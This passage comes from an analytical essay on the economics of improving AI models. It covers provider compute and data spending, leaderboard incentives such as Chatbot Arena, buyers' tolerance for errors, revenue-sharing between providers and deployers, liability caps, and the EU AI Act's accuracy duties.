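Without further training, the result often performed about as well as the new base model's own fine-tuned version. If this worked for the invoice fix, the provider would save the cost of another tuning run but still have to pay for regression tests.

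The subtraction and addition work only if the two base models have weights of the same shape, so the method suits an update within a model family better than a move to a larger model. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) suggests removing or repeating layers when the models have different numbers of layers. A company that rents a closed model can't use any of these methods itself, because it has no access to the weights. When its supplier retires the old model, it has to pay for the tuning again or do without it.

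## What providers spend on and why

AI providers don't publish separate budgets for general scale-up and targeted fixes. Company accounts separate computing from other costs, and outside estimates separate research from the cost of serving customers. These figures roughly show how much money a provider has available and which purposes could have taken a large share of it, but they can't show whether the provider divides it well.

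### Computing

The largest training runs take surprisingly little of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three companies spent on the runs that produced their released models, counting pretraining and post-training together:

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
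|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to assume what the chips cost per hour and how fully each run used them. Still, most of the money clearly went to work other than the final runs. This spending doesn't fit the distinction between general and targeted work, because an experiment might test a better method for all pretraining or a grader for one kind of spreadsheet.

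The split between pretraining and post-training in final runs also varies by provider. DeepSeek's post-training cost a little over a tenth as much as its pretraining, while xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute in the final training of GPT-5 than of GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A smaller final run doesn't mean a provider has cut its research.

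Total spending has since grown a great deal. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to the company's filing for a sale of shares (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that compute cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's filing also sets out plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

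These totals include the cost of answering customers' requests, so they overstate how much providers spend on improving models. They also include the cost of some targeted fixes, since retrieval, tools and longer reasoning use compute when a customer asks a question.

Anthropic has published one finer breakdown. It estimated that in the week of July 13–20, 2026, safety work took about 6% of its research compute and AI-driven research took about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Each category can include both general and targeted work. AI-driven research can produce a better pretraining method or a fix for one weak spot, and safety work can mean studying how models behave in general or correcting a specific failure.

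### Experts, data and training environments

The closest published proxy for spending on targeted fixes is what providers pay for human experts and training environments. The technology news site The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion on these that year, rising to $8 billion in 2030. The $1 billion is about a ninth of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2025. If final training runs again took about a tenth of research compute, OpenAI would have spent about as much on experts and environments as on the final runs.

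The Information also reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for everything else, including salaries, so Anthropic could not have spent more than that on data unless the reported $4.1 billion for training already included some data spending.

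Epoch AI's *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (January 2026) gives typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, with some complex tasks costing far more. Contracts often run to six or seven figures. Mercor, which recruits experts to write and grade such tasks, said in October 2025 that it paid these experts an average of more than $85 an hour and more than $1.5 million a day in total. Prices may well have changed since.

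At $1,000 per task, 1,000 tasks for each of 1,000 weak regions would cost $1 billion. Either company could afford that, so the price of tasks alone doesn't explain why so many weak regions remain. The provider also has to find the regions, get reliable graders for them and check for regressions.

Most spending on experts is targeted, because somebody has to choose which subject the experts will cover. A provider may also pay people to compare answers to all kinds of requests, which is general spending. A licence for a large collection of books could serve either purpose.

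### Which weak regions attract money

The earlier ranking rule prioritises the failures that do the most harm per dollar needed to fix them. A profit-maximising company would use the same rule but replace harm to users with its own gain from preventing the failure, mainly extra revenue, lower liability and any benefit to its own work.

There is some evidence that revenue guides spending on training. Denain and Wu estimate that one video model, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for 2025, and the Hailuo product brought in 32.7% of the company's revenue. They note that spending on a model tends to rise with its commercial importance. But video models are also expensive to train, so the similar shares don't prove that MiniMax set its training budget by revenue.

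A fix earns more if customers notice it. Gans models users who learn where a system is reliable by trying it, and who assume that similar tasks have similar reliability. If the provider improves the system on tasks close to the ones they already use it for, they soon notice and try slightly harder tasks, but they may never discover an improvement on tasks they gave up on long ago. The provider therefore has a commercial reason to build on what the system already does well instead of starting with what it does worst, even where fixing the worst weaknesses would benefit users more in the long run.

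Providers have two reasons to spend on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Fixes cost less, because a program can grade the model's practice, and the result is easier to sell, because customers can catch mistakes before they do damage. A programmer, for example, can run the model's code to see whether it works. When someone asks for advice about a neighbour's boundary fence, neither they nor the provider can easily check the answer.

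Providers also gain directly from models that help with AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals otherwise. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so growth has to slow soon, but the trend shows how much OpenAI's own staff now use the product.

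A simple formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt shows why this use is so valuable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes it as

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

where labour includes work done by AI. If better coding agents double the effective labour, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. The return on each further unit of compute rises by the same factor, and if the company then doubles its compute as well, progress doubles. In this formula, a targeted improvement in research coding is a complement to compute, and hence to much of general scale-up.

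The size of the effect is disputed. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below 50%, arguing that more productive researchers gave Anthropic a strong reason to buy more compute, and that compute also sped up the work. On either estimate, a provider has a reason to fix weaknesses in research coding that it wouldn't have for weaknesses in, say, translating Pashto.

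Programming brings in revenue, is fairly easy to check and helps the provider's own research, so its large share of attention doesn't show which of these motives matters most. Mathematics is a better test because it probably brings in much less revenue directly. Providers have still worked hard on it, which suggests that ease of checking matters a lot, though the prestige of solving famous problems may matter too.

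### When rankings guide the work

Buyers can't observe every region, so many rely on public rankings. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies how strongly to reward work that can be measured when the same person also does work that can't. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers may neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

In the simplest version, an agent divides its effort between measured and unmeasured work. The best reward per unit of measured work is

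(B₁ − B₂t)/(1 + ρσ²k).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a unit of measured and unmeasured work, and t is how much unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. In the denominator, σ² is the noise in the measurement, ρ is the agent's dislike of risk, and k is how fast the cost of measured work rises. If there is no noise and both kinds of work are equally beneficial, the best reward is the full value of the work when t is 0, half of it when t is 0.5, and nothing when t is 1.

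For AI, the measured work is whatever raises a model's ranking, and the unmeasured work includes fixing weaknesses in areas the ranking covers poorly. The formula implies that buyers should give a ranking less weight when climbing it requires providers to take engineers off those fixes. But no single buyer sets the reward, because it comes from thousands of customers, investors and journalists who all look at the same ranking.

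On Gans's bridge, for example, a provider paid according to a score that counts gaps would put its next pylon in whichever span was slightly cheaper to work on, even though users would gain far more from a pylon in the long span.

Chatbot Arena is the best-documented case of a ranking that providers try to climb. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from users' votes, while 83 open models together received about 30%.

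They also trained a small model on different data mixtures. Increasing the site's share of the mixture from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on the academic test MMLU did not improve. Holmström and Milgrom's theory would predict this pattern. However, a model graded ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how much the small model would have gained with human voters.

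LMArena, which ran the site, disputed several of the figures. It said that any provider could test as many versions as it liked, that it had made this policy public a year earlier, and that a released model's score rests on new votes. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers who wrote the critique worked at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking, and LMArena depends on providers' cooperation.

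New votes remove only part of the top scorer's lead if voters like some versions more than others. Suppose a provider tests 27 equally good versions, and chance alone moves their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top scorer will start about 20 points too high, and new votes will remove the whole advantage. If the versions also differ in how much voters like them, again with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer will start about 28 points above the average version and keep about 14 of those points however many new votes it gets. Whether users gain from those 14 points depends on whether voters' tastes match what users need.

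In April 2025, Meta submitted to LMArena a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, and this version ranked second. The version that Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from providers, and it changed the rules.

Later work suggests that the very top of such a ranking means little. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing two well-chosen votes out of about 57,000 changed which model came first. A provider that delays a fix to gain a few points may be competing for a difference that the votes can't reliably establish.

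### Buyers with costly errors

Some customers should be willing to pay for evenness even if rankings ignore it. Gans compares two providers, one with a lower mean error and one with fewer very large errors. A user with error tolerance q values a system at

1 − m/q − φv/q²,

where m is the average of the local error, v is the average of its square, and φ sets how much extra harm large errors do. Call the provider with the better average H and the more even one L, so that m is lower for H and v is lower for L. The two are equally good for a user whose tolerance is

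q* = φ(v_H − v_L)/(m_L − m_H).

Users whose tolerance is above a cutoff should choose H, and the rest should choose L. If large errors do more harm, the cutoff rises and more users prefer L, the even system.

As an example, let H have coverage λ = 2 and randomly scattered points (CV = 1), and let L have λ = 1.2 and a CV of 0.5. With Gans's formulas for gaps that follow a gamma distribution, L's mean error is 4% higher than H's, but its average squared error is 13% lower. If φ is 1, the cutoff is 0.95:

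| Tolerance for error (q) | Value of H | Value of L | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Below 0 | Below 0 | Neither |
| 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.15 | L |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.77 | Equal |
| 2.00 | 0.904 | 0.902 | H |

The careful buyer gains nearly 30% by choosing L, while the tolerant buyer hardly gains from choosing H. A provider could therefore charge some customers noticeably more for evenness, but the market is limited because tolerant buyers do slightly better with H and buyers with a tolerance below about 0.31 would use neither system.

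A specialist provider also can't fall far behind on average performance and still expect cautious customers to stay, at least if harm grows with the square of the error. With the same formulas, if H's points are randomly scattered and L's are perfectly even, L can have the lower average squared error only if its mean error is less than 22% higher than H's.

Gans suggests that H can also compete for cautious customers by warning them when an answer is likely to be wrong. These warnings could cost less than making the system's performance more even.

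Buying behaviour in 2026 only loosely fits this sorting. Some doctors use specialist tools such as OpenEvidence, although the NYU study described earlier found that general models answered better on average. Gans's model would predict this choice if the specialist tools made fewer dangerous mistakes, but neither of the two medical comparisons established that they do. Doctors may also choose OpenEvidence because it cites medical journals and is free to them.

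Anthropic's sales suggest that business customers care a good deal about overall quality. Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. Together with the first-half total, these figures imply that revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters. He attributes the slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker in practice than its rivals', and mentions customers' concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. These figures do not separate buyers by what an error costs them, so they cannot properly test the sorting result.

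Many companies also avoid the choice by buying from several providers. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% said they were using five or more models. A company that uses one model for contracts and another for marketing copy needs each to be good only at its own tasks, so it has less reason to pay any single provider for a model with fewer weak spots.

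### Who pays for a fix

When a firm builds a product on another company's model, either company could fix a weak spot in it. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) treats this as a bargain. The two companies first agree how to divide the revenue. The provider then brings the general model to some level of performance, and the firm improves it for its own field. Each company pays for its own work.

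A simple version shows how the division affects both investments. Let the general provider add performance g at a cost of g², let the deployer add f at a cost of f²/2, and let revenue equal g + f. If the provider receives a share s of the revenue, each invests until the last unit costs as much as it earns, which gives

g = s/2 and f = 1 − s.

| Provider's share of revenue | General performance (g) | Deployer's fix (f) | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit | Total profit |
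|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 9/10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

Total profit is highest when the provider gets a third of the revenue, because the deployer can improve performance at lower cost and so needs the stronger incentive to invest. If the provider gets more than two thirds, both are worse off, because the deployer invests so little that the provider's larger share is worth less. A single firm that did both jobs would choose g = 0.5 and f = 1 and earn 0.75. No division of revenue achieves that, because each side pays the full cost of its work but receives only part of the benefit.

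The general provider has more reason to invest when many deployers share a weakness. With ten identical deployers, each paying it a third of their revenue, it would choose a g of 1.67, compared with 0.17 for one deployer. So it makes sense for the provider to fix poor arithmetic, which affects nearly every deployer, and for an insurer to fix how the model reads its claim forms.

Laufer and colleagues show that a deployer may also use the general model without improving it (free-riding) or not use it at all (abstaining). A hospital might free-ride if even its first improvement would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. The weak region then remains unless the provider fixes it.

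General providers usually charge by the amount of text processed, not by a share of revenue as in the model. A deployer with a fixed number of requests therefore keeps all the extra revenue from its fix, so it has a stronger incentive to make one than in the model. The provider gains from making a fix itself only if customers make more requests, pay more for each one or stay when they would otherwise have left. It may even lose some revenue in the short run, because a fix reduces the failed attempts and retries that customers pay for.

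### When somebody else bears the cost

The bargain covers only the provider and the deployer. If an error harms anyone else, the only reasons they might have to prevent it are legal, reputational or moral. The invoice fix described earlier cost $100,000 and prevented $200,000 of harm. If most of the wrong invoices hurt suppliers who had no contract with the provider, the provider would recover the cost of the fix only if it would otherwise have borne at least half of the harm itself, through lost customers or compensation.

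Caps on liability weaken a provider's motive to fix weak spots more than its motive to improve average performance. Software contracts commonly limit what a provider owes each customer, often to the fees paid over the previous year. With a limit of $10,000, a provider may owe $100,000 if 100 customers lose $1,000 each, but at most $10,000 if one customer loses $1 million. It would save more by preventing the small losses, although the large one does ten times as much harm. Uneven systems tend to produce rare, severe failures like the large loss, so a cap removes much of the penalty for unevenness.

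The same problem occurs inside the customer's organisation. In Gans's model, a worker saves effort by giving a task to AI, but the employer bears the cost of mistakes. With randomly scattered points, the employer's threshold is still 6λq = 2, but if the effort saved is worth a quarter as much as a flawless answer, the worker will rely on the system once 6λq reaches 1.6. A provider paid by usage then earns money from tasks on which its customer loses, and has less reason to improve the system's performance on them.

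Courts have so far often held the organisation that used the AI responsible. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the chatbot on its website had wrongly described the rules for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Such rulings affect the company that built the model only if deployers demand better terms or switch to another supplier.

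The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, moves some of the risk to the maker. It counts software as a product and lets an injured person claim compensation for a defect without proving negligence. But it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, not for purely financial losses, so a company that paid the wrong amount on an invoice could not claim under it.

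### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is more direct because it sets duties before anyone is harmed. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The Act sets no minimum figure because the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose.

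Several provisions concern how evenly a system performs across different people. Article 10 requires data that are sufficiently representative of the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and that take account of the places and circumstances of use. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe performance for specific persons or groups where appropriate. The technical file must give accuracy for such groups as well as overall, so a provider cannot document only a good average.

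These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them from August 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. A breach can then cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

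Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began on August 2, 2025 and which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. They have to give firms that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, but they don't have to make performance even. If a firm turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants, the firm normally takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. The legal duty to fix the weak region therefore often falls on the company that knows the field but can't retrain the underlying model.

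The Act's idea of evenness is also narrower than Gans's, because it concerns only groups of people, while many weak regions are groups of tasks. A hiring tool might be equally accurate for men and women and for every age group, yet misread any CV laid out in two columns. The general duty of accuracy could still cover that failure, but the required breakdown by group would probably not reveal it.
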